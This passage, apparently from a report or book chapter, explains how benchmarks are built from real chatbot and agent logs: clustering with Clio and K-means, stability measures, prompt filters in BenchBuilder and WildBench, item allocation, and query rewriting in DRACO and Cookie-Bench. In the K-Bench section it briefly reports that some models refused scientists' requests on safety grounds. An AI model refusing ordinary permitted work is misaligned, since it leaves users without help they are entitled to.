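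Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole pipeline on conversations whose categories they knew. They chose 20 broad categories, then had Claude split these into narrower ones and generate 19,476 conversations from them in 15 languages. Clio clustered the conversations and assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. Accuracy was 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, which had 18 categories. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlap between categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

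The 94% probably overstates how well the method would recover categories from a real log. In this test, the researchers gave Clio the 20 correct categories, so it only had to match its small clusters to them. They also ran the test without this help, but only as a qualitative check. The artificial conversations are also likely to be tidier than real ones, because Claude wrote each one to fit a single subcategory. A real customer may ask about a late payment, a tax rule and a logo in the same chat.

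### Categories that people write in advance

The alternative to clustering is a fixed taxonomy, a list of defined categories. Ma and colleagues had a language model sort their Australian WildChat conversations into the 24 categories that Chatterji and colleagues had used for ChatGPT, such as translation, computer programming and tutoring. These categories form seven larger groups.

The main benefit of using someone else's list is that the results become comparable. Ma and colleagues could subtract each group's worldwide share from its Australian share and report the difference in percentage points. With clusters, comparison is difficult even within a single company. If the invoicing firm clusters its messages again next year, it will get new groups with different boundaries, and it will be hard to tell whether late payments have become more common or the cluster now includes messages that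 used to be grouped elsewhere. A fixed list can also have empty categories, which clustering can't produce because it only groups messages that people sent. If "sales tax" is on the firm's list and no message falls under it, someone may ask why.

A fixed list can only count the kinds of task it includes. When Anthropic ran Clio on WildChat, it found many requests to write prompts for image generators. In the list that Ma and colleagues used, such a request could go under creating an image or creative ideation, among others. The model sorting the queries will choose one of these, and the resulting percentages won't show that the list lacked a category for this need. A large "other" category can be a warning, but only if the model uses it when in doubt.

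Builders can combine the two methods. Ma and colleagues read 100 conversations that mentioned Australian matters, derived ten subject labels from them, such as housing, immigration and healthcare, and had a model apply these labels to the rest. They then compared the model's labels with human ones on 100 random conversations. Cohen's kappa, which is zero when two labelers agree only as often as expected by chance and one when they always agree, was 0.715. Researchers usually describe this as substantial agreement.

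If chance alone would make the labels match 15% of the time, a kappa of 0.715 means that the person and the model gave different labels to about 24% of conversations. The shares of the ten categories could be more accurate than the individual labels, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The kappa also covers only the ten subject labels, so it is little evidence of how reliably the model sorted conversations into the 24 general categories.

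For *LifeSearch*, Wang and colleagues similarly had a model classify crowd workers' requests by main purpose into seven areas, including financial market analysis, policy and government data, and everyday facts. Most of the areas' names describe subjects rather than purposes.

The three approaches differ in what the software compares, where the categories come from, and what gets lost:

| | ShellBench | Clio | Fixed taxonomy |
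|---|---|---|---|
| What the software works on | The text of each request | A short summary of each conversation | The conversation and a list of definitions |
| Source of the categories | K-means | K-means, then a model that builds a hierarchy | People, before the sorting |
| What drops out | Requests outside the 250 largest clusters, and 17 incoherent clusters | Clusters that are too small or reveal private details | Nothing, but unforeseen requests go into ill-fitting categories or "other" |

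### Same topic, different task

A benchmark needs to group requests that call for the same kind of work, because they need the same kind of grading. Embeddings of raw messages often group them by topic instead. For example, the invoicing firm might receive the messages "where do I enter my new bank details" and "write an email telling my customers about my new bank details". These will probably end up close together because both are about a change of bank. But an expert can look up the correct answer to the first, while a grader would have to assess the tone and completeness of the email written for the second. The second message has more in common with "write a polite reminder to a client who hasn't paid", which may well be in another cluster.

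Pasted text makes this worse. If someone writes "make this friendlier" above a 400-word email about a broken boiler, the embedding mostly reflects the boiler. Clusters may also form around shared wording, such as a popular prompt template or the same opening.

Clio's summaries offer some control over how conversations are grouped. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the question they ask about each conversation affects which ones end up together. Asking about the overall topic groups conversations differently than asking about the user's prompting style. To group queries by task, a benchmark builder would ask what the user wants the assistant to do, perhaps adding that the answer should leave out the subject matter.

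Even grouping queries by what the user requested doesn't always separate different tasks. In an example from WildChat that Tamkin and colleagues give, a user pasted in a quiz question about the American colonists, and Clio put it in a cluster named "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics". Answering a quiz and writing one are different tasks, and the requests come mostly from students in the first case and teachers in the second.

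The categories at the top of the hierarchy are even vaguer. "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" contains both a philosophical question about which concepts are real and a programmer's question about using less memory when training a model. A reader would learn almost nothing from a benchmark score for that category.

Clio is for browsing logs, and its cluster names are useful for that. A benchmark builder would need to start with the lowest-level clusters, read examples from them (or have someone with permission read them), and split any cluster that contains more than one task.

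### Messages, conversations and people

Builders also have to decide whether each point in the cluster analysis represents a message, a whole conversation or a person, and each choice has its own problems.

Messages often make no sense on their own. "Yes, go ahead" and "same as last time but in blue" are common in conversations with assistants, and a clustering algorithm may put them in a coherent group that is useless as a task category. Summarizing the whole conversation avoids this, but it turns a chat with three requests into one point. Clio's summaries most often left something out of conversations with several requests. Splitting conversations into separate requests before clustering would be more accurate, though it adds another step in which a model can make mistakes.

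A few heavy users can inflate a cluster, as they did with fiction in WildChat, and so can people who coordinate many accounts. In one safety investigation, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. A benchmark builder who selected the largest clusters in that log could have made keyword spam a task category.

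Because there were many accounts, requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster would not have prevented this, and limiting requests per user would not have helped much. A per-user limit does work against single heavy users, but the four steps that Koc and colleagues list for ShellBench do not include one.

Language can also split a category. Multilingual embedding models place translations near each other, but not always near enough to land in the same cluster. The firm's French messages about late payments might form their own cluster or join other French messages in a mixed one, which would make late payments look like a rarer topic than they are. Tamkin and colleagues note that several of Clio's clusters may describe the same behavior, and that clusters on the same subject could have a different mix of languages. BenchBuilder avoids the problem by dropping everything that isn't English,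 but this excludes users who write in other languages, whose tasks may differ. In Clio's data, conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about caring for elderly people.

### Would another run give the same groups?

Most descriptions of benchmarks present one set of clusters, although the same procedure could have produced others. Even the random choice of starting centers (programmers call the number that determines it the seed) can change the outcome. Here are three runs of K-means with K = 3 on the six messages from before:

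| Run | Centers start at messages | Final clusters | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 4 | {1, 3}, {2}, {4, 5, 6} | 12.5 |
| B | 3, 5 and 6 | {1, 3}, {2, 6}, {4, 5} | 13 |
| C | 1, 4 and 6 | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6} | 14 |

In each run, the algorithm stops because no message is closer to another center than to its own. Software often repeats K-means from several starting points and keeps the result with the lowest J, which would be run A. But run B's categories are probably more useful for a help desk: correcting account details (messages 1 and 3), payments that have gone astray (2 and 6), and chasing late payers (4 and 5). J measures only distances, which come from a model that wasn't trained to sort support requests.

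We can measure how much two groupings agree by counting the pairs of messages that are together in both or apart in both. Six messages form 15 pairs. Run A puts four pairs in the same cluster (1–3, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6), and run C also puts four together (1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 4–5). Two pairs, 1–3 and 4–5, are together in both runs, and nine are apart in both. The runs therefore agree on 11 of 15 pairs, or 73%. This percentage is called the Rand index, and it overstates the agreement. With many small clusters, most pairs are apart in any grouping, so even two random groupings would agree on most of them.

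The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that both groupings put together, which is 2 here. E is the number we would expect by chance. We get it by multiplying the numbers of pairs that the two groupings put together and dividing by the total number of pairs, so E = 4 × 4 / 15 ≈ 1.07. M is the average of the two groupings' numbers, (4 + 4) / 2 = 4, which S would equal if the groupings were identical. The ARI is therefore (2 − 1.07) / (4 − 1.07) ≈ 0.32. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average.

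The invoicing firm could run K-means ten times with different seeds, calculate the ARI for each of the 45 pairs of runs, and take the average. It could then repeat this with another embedding model, with a different K, and with random halves of the log, comparing only the messages that two halves share. There is no generally accepted passing mark, but if the average between seeds were 0.5, the firm couldn't rely much on the size of any one cluster.

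Low stability doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. Tamkin and colleagues observe that types of conversation form a continuum rather than separate clusters, and that K-means still works surprisingly well for picking out neighborhoods. If customers' messages vary gradually from "change my bank details" to "a payment went to the wrong account", there are many reasonable places to draw the line. Each run may produce coherent clusters that a reviewer would approve, but different runs may group many of the messages in between differently.

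Arbitrary borders between clusters become a problem when they influence the score. Suppose the firm wants 30 test items and takes ten from each cluster. Run A has split the messages about bank accounts into two clusters, so 20 items are about bank accounts and ten are about unpaid invoices. Run C has split the messages about unpaid invoices instead, which reverses those counts. A model that answers 90% of the bank account questions and 60% of the unpaid invoice questions correctly would score 80% on a benchmark from run A and 70% on one from run C, even though the model and the customers are the same.

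BenchBuilder is exposed to this effect because it draws two prompts from each cluster it selects. Sampling from each cluster in proportion to its number of messages largely avoids the problem. Both runs would then produce 15 items on each subject, and the expected score would be 75% in both. Proportional sampling doesn't help with messages that the clustering left out. It also doesn't help builders who use only the largest clusters, because a different seed can push a cluster above or below the cutoff.

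The firm could interpret its ARI by comparing it with how well people agree. Two support employees could each sort the same 200 messages into piles, without seeing the algorithm's clusters or each other's piles. If their piles have an ARI of 0.6 with each other, and the algorithm's clusters have 0.55 with each of theirs, the algorithm groups the messages about as well as a colleague would. If the algorithm reaches only 0.2 with their piles, the firm should check what the algorithm has grouped the messages by. If the two employees reach only 0.2 with each other, they probably need to agree on what counts as a task before any software can sort messages for them.

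## Which queries are kept, and which are thrown away?

Suppose the invoicing firm's staff have agreed on what counts as a task, and the clusters match their judgment. The firm still has room for only 200 of its customers' 40,000 messages, so it will discard at least 99.5% of them. Few benchmark builders choose messages at random, though that would be the simplest rule. Most want demanding requests, and many use a language model to find them.

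### Seven yes-or-no questions

BenchBuilder automated this kind of selection in 2024. After Li and colleagues had sorted their Chatbot Arena prompts into about 4,000 topics, GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities. The number it found, from 0 to 7, is the prompt's quality score. To see how common each quality was, the researchers had a cheaper model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, label 75,000 prompts:

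| Quality | What the prompt must call for | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | A well-defined output | 57.3% |
| Domain knowledge | Knowledge of a particular field | 63.4% |
| Complexity | Handling several components or levels of depth | 35.0% |
| Problem-solving | Analyzing a problem and working out a solution | 34.9% |
| Creativity | A creative approach | 26.1% |
| Technical accuracy | A precise and technically correct answer | 39.0% |
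| Real-world application | Something of practical use | 87.9% |

BenchBuilder drops every prompt that scores below 6 and every topic with an average score below 5. (The average must include the dropped prompts, since otherwise no topic could fall below 6.) This left more than 500 topics. The program picked 250 of them at random and drew two prompts from each to make the 500-item benchmark Arena-Hard. Arena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, originally described the process slightly differently in April 2024, giving a cutoff of 6 for the topic average and reporting that 250 topics passed.

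Only 17.9% of the 75,000 prompts scored 6 or more, and 0.2% had all seven qualities. A prompt that scores 6 or more lacks at most one quality, so it must have at least two of domain knowledge, problem-solving and technical accuracy. Few requests for stories or personal advice have two of these. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) reports a score of 3 for a request for a story about a man with an iPhone who is transported to the 1930s, and 6 for a request for the exact recipe of a nutrient solution for growing lettuce. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the seven qualities may favor technical subjects.

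Dana's message about her old account number would probably fail too. It is specific and practical and needs a correct answer, but it requires no creativity and little analysis. The same is true of most help desk messages.

None of the seven questions is about whether models get the prompt wrong. A request for Python code to find the first day of the current month and the last day of a three-month period counts as "hard" on Chatbot Arena, although most models of 2025 could probably write it. A request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result used in game theory, doesn't count as hard. But the score predicts differences between models. When Li and colleagues sampled 50 prompts for each score, GPT-4's lead over the weaker Llama 2 70B grew as the score rose.

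The labels are somewhat noisy. On 200 prompts, GPT-4-Turbo agreed 85.6% of the time with the majority vote of three other language models, with no human labels for comparison. Because the cutoff is close to the maximum, one wrong label is often enough to move a prompt across it. The share of prompts that qualify also depends on when and how it is measured. It was about 18% to 20% in 2024 and about a third by November 2025. Users may have started making more demanding requests, or the labeling models may have applied the criteria more loosely.

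### Two prompts per topic, whatever its size

Suppose n prompts in a topic have passed the filter. The topic has roughly a one-in-two chance of being one of the 250 chosen, and if it is, each of its prompts has a 2/n chance of selection. Each prompt's overall chance is therefore about 1/n. A prompt from a topic with ten qualifying prompts is 100 times as likely to enter the benchmark as one from a topic with 1,000, and both topics count equally in the score.

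The Arena-Hard score is therefore an average over topics rather than over requests. This prevents the kind of repetition found in AlpacaEval, an older benchmark with more than 20 recipe requests among its 805 items. But it also makes the score depend on where the clustering algorithm draws the borders between topics, as in the invoicing firm's runs A and C.

### How WildBench filtered WildChat

WildBench came out at about the same time and used a different set of rules. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, started with a million WildChat conversations and removed:

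- queries shorter than 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) or longer than 3,000
- conversations with more than five turns, because long ones tend to mix several subjects
- conversations that were toxic or not in English
- queries that were nearly identical to another one, judging by their embeddings
- all but the last conversation from each device.

Three language models then rated the difficulty of each remaining task on a scale from "very easy" to "very hard". The researchers removed only the tasks that all three rated easy or very easy. From the rest, they sampled 1,500 tasks so that the mix of task categories resembled WildChat's. Human reviewers removed the nonsensical ones, which left 1,024.

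Lin and colleagues introduced these rules for quality or variety, but several of them also change which users and requests the benchmark represents. The minimum length excludes many quick lookups, and the maximum excludes requests to summarize a long pasted document. Keeping one conversation per device makes the benchmark represent people rather than requests, which, as we saw, makes fiction a much smaller part of WildChat.

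### Is matching the categories enough?

Lin and colleagues criticized Arena-Hard for its narrow focus, noting that coding and debugging made up more than 57% of its tasks. They presented WildBench as having a natural distribution of tasks. WildBench's mix of categories is natural, but the tasks within each category are not a natural sample, because the easy ones were removed.

Filtering queries by difficulty can change the mix of topics. In a hypothetical log, 60 of every 100 requests ask for information and 40 are about code. Easy requests make up 80% of the first group and 25% of the second, so removing them leaves 12 requests for information and 30 about code. This raises code's share from 40% to 71%. A builder who restores the original mix will take 60% of the benchmark's items from the 12 information requests and 40% from the 30 code requests.

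Now suppose a model handles 99% of easy requests, 90% of hard information requests and 70% of hard code requests:

| What the score averages over | Score |
|---|---|
| All requests in the log | 89% |
| The hard requests in the log | 76% |
| Hard requests, with categories matched to the log | 82% |

The matched benchmark's score describes neither the whole log nor its hard part. But no single category dominates the benchmark, so it is a better general test than one made up mostly of code. If the aim is to describe people's hard requests, though, a large share of code may be accurate. How large depends on what counts as hard. In LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* (LMArena was Arena's name in 2025), software and IT is the largest field among prompts that seem to come from experts, and its share is much higher among prompts with at least six of BenchBuilder's seven qualities.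 Some of Arena-Hard's 57% probably reflects what hard prompts are like, and some probably comes from BenchBuilder's criteria and equal draws.

Categories also leave out differences between users. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 side-by-side comparisons of models. It found that people in science and engineering mostly wanted help solving problems, while legal professionals often wanted drafts, and that profession affected which models people preferred. A benchmark could therefore contain the right share of legal requests but not test the kinds of legal work users ask for.

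The mix of categories seems to have mattered little for ranking models in 2024. Lin and colleagues compared several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard English prompts, using 14 models. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.965 for Arena-Hard and 0.978 and 0.943 for WildBench's two scoring methods. Arena-Hard had a slight advantage because Chatbot Arena had used the same seven criteria as Arena-Hard to decide which votes counted toward the hard ranking. The 14 models also varied widely in ability, and the mix could easily decide which of two similarly strong models ranks higher.

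### Selected prompts against random ones

To test what selection achieves, Li and colleagues applied BenchBuilder to 150,000 WildChat queries, drew two prompts from each of the 125 topics with the highest quality scores, and compared these 250 prompts with 250 random ones from WildChat. In a second experiment, they compared Arena-Hard with two random samples of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts. For each set of prompts, GPT-4-Turbo judged each model's answers against those of a fixed baseline model, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with that of Chatbot Arena's human voters.

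| | WildChat, selected | WildChat, random | Chatbot Arena, selected | Chatbot Arena, two random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 86.7% | 75.6% | 80.5% | 74.7% and 76.3% |
| Rank correlation with human voters | 91.5% | 45.5% | 94.7% | 64.7% and 72.5% |
| Confidence agreement | 88.6% | 36.4% | 84.2% | 57.5% and 66.1% |

Confidence agreement is an average over pairs of models. When the benchmark and the human votes both clearly separate the two models, the pair counts +1 if they rank the same model higher and −1 if they rank different ones higher. The pair counts 0 if the benchmark can't separate the models.

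As expected, hard prompts separate models better. Suppose two models both handle 95% of routine requests, but one handles 70% of hard requests and the other 50%. If 10% of requests are hard, the models' averages are 92.5% and 90.5%. A benchmark builder would need about 3,000 random items before the 95% confidence intervals around these averages stopped overlapping. With only hard items, 250 are more than enough. But the two-point difference correctly measures how much better the first model does on the average request.

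The low correlation of the random WildChat prompts needs another explanation. They separated three quarters of the model pairs, but their confidence agreement was only 36.4%, so they must have clearly favored the "wrong" model in a good number of cases. Noise from a small sample would mostly produce overlapping intervals, not clear verdicts in the opposite direction. Two systematic differences could be responsible:

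- WildChat's users want different things from Chatbot Arena's visitors, so different models may suit them.
- When both answers to an easy request are fine, an LLM judge may decide by length or layout. Li and colleagues saw such an effect even on their hard prompts, where telling Llama 3.1 70B to answer in as much detail as possible raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5.

Random prompts from Chatbot Arena, the same site as the votes, gave much higher agreement than random WildChat prompts, though still well below that of the selected prompts. This suggests that both the source of the prompts and their selection affect agreement.

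The experiment shows that a few hundred selected prompts and an LLM judge can reproduce a human ranking well, for about $20 per model. It can't show that random samples describe real use less well. A random sample from WildChat represents WildChat's requests by construction, apart from chance variation, and votes by other people on other requests can't show that it is unrepresentative. To test how well each sample describes WildChat's users, someone would have to grade each model's answers to many thousands of WildChat requests and see which sample's scores came closer to the overall average.

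Rank correlation also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. In the example above, a benchmark of hard items would rank the two models correctly but give the weaker one a failure rate of 50%, although fewer than 10% of its users' requests fail. The human ranking used as the standard was based on all kinds of English prompts, including easy ones, with more than 10,000 per model. Arena's original post describes benchmarks like Arena-Hard as a cheap proxy that developers use to choose between models.

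### Do hard prompts only magnify the differences?

If hard prompts showed the same differences between models as ordinary ones, only larger, builders could use them without misleading anyone about which model is better. Some evidence from Arena fits this idea. In November 2025, it introduced Arena Expert, a category for the 5.5% of prompts that a language model judges likely to come from people with advanced knowledge of their field. Among the top 30 models, the gap between the highest and lowest rating was 84 points for expert prompts, 66 for hard prompts and 56 for all prompts. The analysts compared equal numbers of votes because ratings based on fewer votes spread out more by chance.

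But the order of the models changes too. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was about level with an early version of GPT-4 on all English prompts, but fell well behind it in the first ranking for hard English prompts. In December 2025, according to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were practically tied on general prompts, with ratings of 1460 and 1465. On expert prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1545 and Grok 4.1 had 1440. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 105-point lead means winning about 65% of comparisons.

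Both results can be right. Claude was clearly better in the expert ranking, but typical voters saw almost no difference. The expert ranking would therefore mislead a firm whose customers ask routine questions, while a research laboratory that relied on the general ranking would miss a difference that matters.

Some builders also select tasks by how models perform on them. *ClawGym* (2026), a project that generates tasks for AI agents, has a strong agent and a smaller one attempt each candidate task four times. It keeps a task only if the strong agent does reasonably well, the smaller one doesn't score too high, and the strong one scores higher. This guarantees that the benchmark ranks the strong agent above the smaller one. The rule removes every task on which the smaller agent scores higher. With only four attempts per agent, some tasks will also qualify by luck, so the gap between the agents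 will shrink when someone reruns the tasks.

Difficult queries are useful for tracking progress. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark on which the best model already scores 80% is useless from the start, and scores on new ones should start between 0.1% and 10%. That's sensible if the aim is to track progress over several years. But if the invoicing firm's customers get a good answer 90% of the time, a benchmark that represents them has to produce a score of about 90%.

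### Dividing up the places

Whatever the filter, a builder also needs a rule for how many items each category gets. Here are three such rules, applied to an invented version of the invoicing firm's log:

| Category | Messages | Demanding messages | Equal | Proportional | By difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a setting | 22,000 | 1,100 | 50 | 110 | 49 |
| Late payments | 14,000 | 1,400 | 50 | 70 | 62 |
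| Correcting sent invoices | 3,100 | 1,550 | 50 | 15 | 69 |
| Changing payment details | 900 | 450 | 50 | 5 | 20 |

Equal allocation lets the firm compare categories, because each has enough items for a rough score. With proportional allocation, the unweighted average score reflects performance on the average message, but five items give almost no information about performance on payment details. Allocation by difficulty, in proportion to the number of demanding messages in each category, suits a firm that wants to know how well a model performs when customers are in trouble.

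If the firm records how many messages each category has, it can use equal allocation and still recover the overall average by reweighting. In this example, that loses very little precision. If a model answers 98%, 90%, 70% and 70% of the messages in the four categories correctly, the standard error of the overall average is about 1.8 points with proportional allocation and 1.9 with equal allocation and reweighting. Equal allocation with reweighting is probably the best choice for a firm that can draw its items freely. However, the items must be drawn at random within each category, because reweighting can't correct for easy messages that a filter has removed.

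LMArena used the same idea to find out which models were good generalists. It weighted eight occupational fields equally when calculating its ratings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first. It left out smaller fields because giving a few votes a large weight would have made the ratings too noisy.

*DeepResearch Bench*, the best-known case of proportional allocation, tests "deep research" agents such as Perplexity's. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 96,147 queries from a chatbot with web search. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, kept the 44,019 that it classified as requiring several rounds of searching, some analysis and a report, and sorted them into 22 topics. The researchers then scaled the topic counts down to a total of 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese.

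The log determines only the share of tasks in each topic. People with a PhD or more than five years of experience in a field proposed the tasks, with instructions to make them highly challenging. The share of finance tasks, for example, therefore roughly matches users' interest in finance, but the tasks are what experts think a difficult finance question looks like. The filter also seems to have been lenient, since it is hard to believe that 46% of the messages to a general chatbot needed a research report. If many of them did not, the topic shares partly describe ordinary searches.

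Other benchmarks of this type keep even less of the log's proportions. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) used a pool of more than 98,000 real queries as material for 140 tasks, but the split into 40 everyday tasks and 100 academic ones was the researchers' own choice. DRACO's tasks came from dissatisfied users, but they kept its log's mix of subjects.

### Requests that are hard to grade

Queries are also thrown away for reasons other than difficulty. *RealClawBench* (2026) turned logged sessions with OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands for developers, into tasks that a program can check. The researchers kept a session only if they could work out what the user wanted, rebuild the files the agent had been working on, write a reliable automatic check and release the content safely. A request such as "Extract the dates from these files" can meet all four conditions, but "Make this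 page look less cluttered" usually can't, because no program can tell whether the user would be satisfied.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this by randomly drawing 200 of about 18,000 user sessions on K-Dense Web, a platform where scientists give work to AI agents. It used each user's first message word for word, along with any attached files. A panel of three LLM judges graded the results without reference answers.

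Even here, the researchers dropped 22 sessions. They kept only those that all nine models completed, so that every model's average would cover the same tasks, and some models had refused certain requests for safety reasons. This makes the comparison fair, but the benchmark doesn't count those refusals, which would have been bad results for the scientists who sent the requests.

The randomly sampled tasks were difficult. No model met the standard for acceptable work according to all three judges, and all the models failed the same 12.4% of tasks. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable option when users' ordinary requests are difficult, as they are on a platform for scientists. The researchers still could not say which model was best, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average but two of the three judges put Claude Opus 5 first.

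### What people use now

The second version of Arena-Hard, released in 2025, has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. The creative writing prompts address the technical slant of the original. The benchmark seems to have been inactive since then. The files in LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection date from April and May 2025, and the ten best models in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* results are all from 2024.

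Arena itself has moved to live rankings, such as Arena Expert, which use new prompts and human votes instead of a fixed test set. But the mix of prompts behind these rankings also changes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began in March 2026 to turn 10% of its ordinary single-model chats into comparisons of two models. These comparisons involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding, and their votes have counted toward the rankings since May. In June, Arena added a ranking of agents based on signals such as whether users download the files an agent makes.

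Chat benchmarks such as WildBench grade one response, but many people now give an AI agent a job that takes many steps. Newer projects based on real use, including RealClawBench, K-Bench and ShellBench, therefore take their tasks from agent logs. Yu et al. (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, modeled their tasks on patterns in real users' behavior, and none of the 57 models they tested scored above 15%. They conclude that the difficulty comes from how users behave rather than from complicated tasks. If they are right, a filter based on the complexity of a single prompt will miss much of what makes real requests hard.

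*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) introduced a benchmark that refines DeepResearch Bench's prompts and adds checklists, and *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) includes DeepResearch Bench among its test sets. Both therefore use the topic shares that Du and colleagues took from one chatbot's users in 2025 or earlier.

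## What changes when a real query is rewritten as a test item?

Few selected queries go into a benchmark exactly as users typed them. K-Bench used scientists' messages word for word, but the scientists had attached the files they were asking about, and the judges worked without reference answers. Most builders lack such files and need reference answers, so they rewrite the queries, sometimes so heavily that only the subject remains.

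### Why builders rarely use raw queries

Queries are rewritten partly to remove personal data. Deleting names isn't enough, because a phrase like "the only orthodontist in our village" can also identify someone. For *DRACO*, Perplexity had a language model replace 29 kinds of identifier with placeholders. These include passwords, license plates, order numbers, and combinations of job title and employer that point to one person.

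The AI company MiroMind went further for *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks. It discarded all queries that contained private messages, confidential documents or personal financial records, and swapped the names in the rest for realistic substitutes, which keep the queries readable. Discarding whole queries removes some subjects from the benchmark. For example, someone who wants help comparing two pension offers probably has to paste in financial records.

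Many messages also depend on something that a grader doesn't have, such as a spreadsheet, the user's calendar or an earlier conversation. Other messages are too vague for a reference answer. If a customer asks the invoicing firm "is the pro plan worth it?", two experts could reasonably give opposite answers. Some reference answers also go out of date, so "Any new tax rules I should know about?" may need a new one every few months unless the builder fixes a date.

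### How far the rewriting goes

Dana's message about her old account number could enter a benchmark in at least four forms:

| Degree of rewriting | What the message might become |
|---|---|
| Light edit | "switched banks but invoices still show old acct, 3 already sent!!" |
| Clear question | "I switched banks, but my invoices still show the old account number. Three invoices have already gone out. How do I fix this?" |
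| Added detail and scope | "I run a bakery in Lyon with 40 business customers and changed banks in April 2026. Compare three ways of correcting invoices under French and German rules, and cite the official guidance." |
| New task on the same theme | An invented florist's inbox, 150 invented invoices, and the request "Find out who has our old bank details and draft a message to them." |

A support employee would answer the clear question much as she would have answered Dana. The version with added scope requires a research report, which Dana never wanted. The florist's task might be a good test of an AI agent, but it shares only its subject with Dana's message.

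*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models build web pages and small apps, uses lightly edited requests. Of its 1,000 requests, 514 came from real users and crowd workers wrote the other 486. Reviewers removed personal details, replaced product names with general descriptions, and merged each multi-turn conversation into one message. They kept slang and informal phrasing, and did not change the user's requirements or the difficulty.

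Light edits were enough because a filter had already removed most of the requests that needed more, including most vague ones. A language model checked each request on seven points, such as whether its aim was clear and whether it depended on outside services. It rejected real users' requests mainly because they referred to particular websites or private systems, or were too short to define what the user wanted. The paper gives 1,000 as both the number of candidates and the size of the finished benchmark, so readers can't tell how many requests the filter removed.

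Some loosely worded requests still made it into the benchmark, and they may have been harder than they looked. The models scored highest on requests of medium difficulty, and Yang and colleagues attribute the lower scores on easy requests to a lack of constraints.

### DRACO, step by step

*DRACO*, from February 2026, describes a much heavier kind of rewriting in detail and includes the prompts. Its 100 tasks cover ten domains. Perplexity made them in five steps, each of which took the tasks further from what users had typed:

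| Step | What Perplexity did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Drew 1,000 difficult English requests from tens of millions, using signs of user dissatisfaction as the measure of difficulty | Requests that went well are missing, as are other languages |
| Clean | Had a model remove personal data and resolve ambiguities | The model decides what the user meant |
| Augment | Had a model add a role for the user, an output format, sources, dates, comparisons and regions | Requests become longer, broader and more precise |
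| Filter | Had a model keep only objective, bounded and challenging tasks | Questions of taste and personal advice drop out |
| Curate | Drew 100 tasks to match the mix of domains in actual use, and had in-house experts review them | The domains are in proportion, but the wording and difficulty are not |

The sampling and cleaning steps partly work against each other. Users can be unhappy because the product made a mistake or because they asked a vague question and got an answer to a different one. A sample of unhappy users' requests probably contains many vague questions, and cleaning then removes the vagueness that may have caused their dissatisfaction.

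Even rewriting a query to protect privacy can change what it asks for. One example in Perplexity's prompt is a message from someone whose acquaintance John has high cholesterol, according to a named doctor. The user asks which lifestyle changes "actually work". The sample rewrite removes John and the doctor, but it also asks for dietary changes, exercise protocols and their relative effectiveness in clinical research, when the user might have been happy with a three-sentence answer.

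Perplexity augmented the queries by running six prompts in a row, each adding one kind of detail. It justifies this by saying that its users' deep research requests tend to succeed when they include more context and a well-defined scope. The rewritten requests therefore resemble those of people who already get good results.

The paper prints one request from each domain before and after this step. One begins "tax efficient investing with irregular freelance income base on my situation" and grows from 21 words to 134. The user is now a 42-year-old graphic designer in Toronto who earns 95,000 Canadian dollars and has children aged 8 and 11. She wants to know which combination of three types of savings account will leave her with the most money by 2032. According to the published procedure, the model received only the short version, so it must have made up these details. The cleaning step was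 meant to remove users' cities, and the augmentation step then added an invented one.

Other requests barely changed. A question about who counts as an independent director under NASDAQ rules was rewritten in full sentences with the same content. One benchmark can therefore contain items from several rows of the table about Dana.

Perplexity reports that the tasks require information from 40 countries, but this figure is weak evidence of what its users want to know about. Some of the variety comes from the augmentation, because one of the six prompts told the model to add two to four regions to a request.

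The filter mainly tested whether several experts would agree on what makes a good answer. "What's the best programming language for beginners?" fails, and so does a request for the five biggest challenges of a privacy law, because lawyers would choose different ones. A request for the five largest funds by assets passes. The model also had instructions to reject requests that relied on attachments or private accounts, or that asked for an action, such as sending an email. These rules make grading more reliable but exclude much of what people ask assistants for.

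Outside experts wrote a rubric for each finished task, with 39.3 criteria on average. They worked from the rewritten version, so a reply that would have satisfied the original user could lose most of the points. For example, a clear general explanation of whether freelancers should spread out their contributions would miss any criteria on Ontario tax rates.

*DRACO* acknowledges that augmentation may over-specify tasks and reduce the natural variety of requests. Another limitation it lists is that each task is a single message, so models get no credit for asking a useful question. A human adviser would probably have replied by asking the freelancer where she lived and whether she had children.

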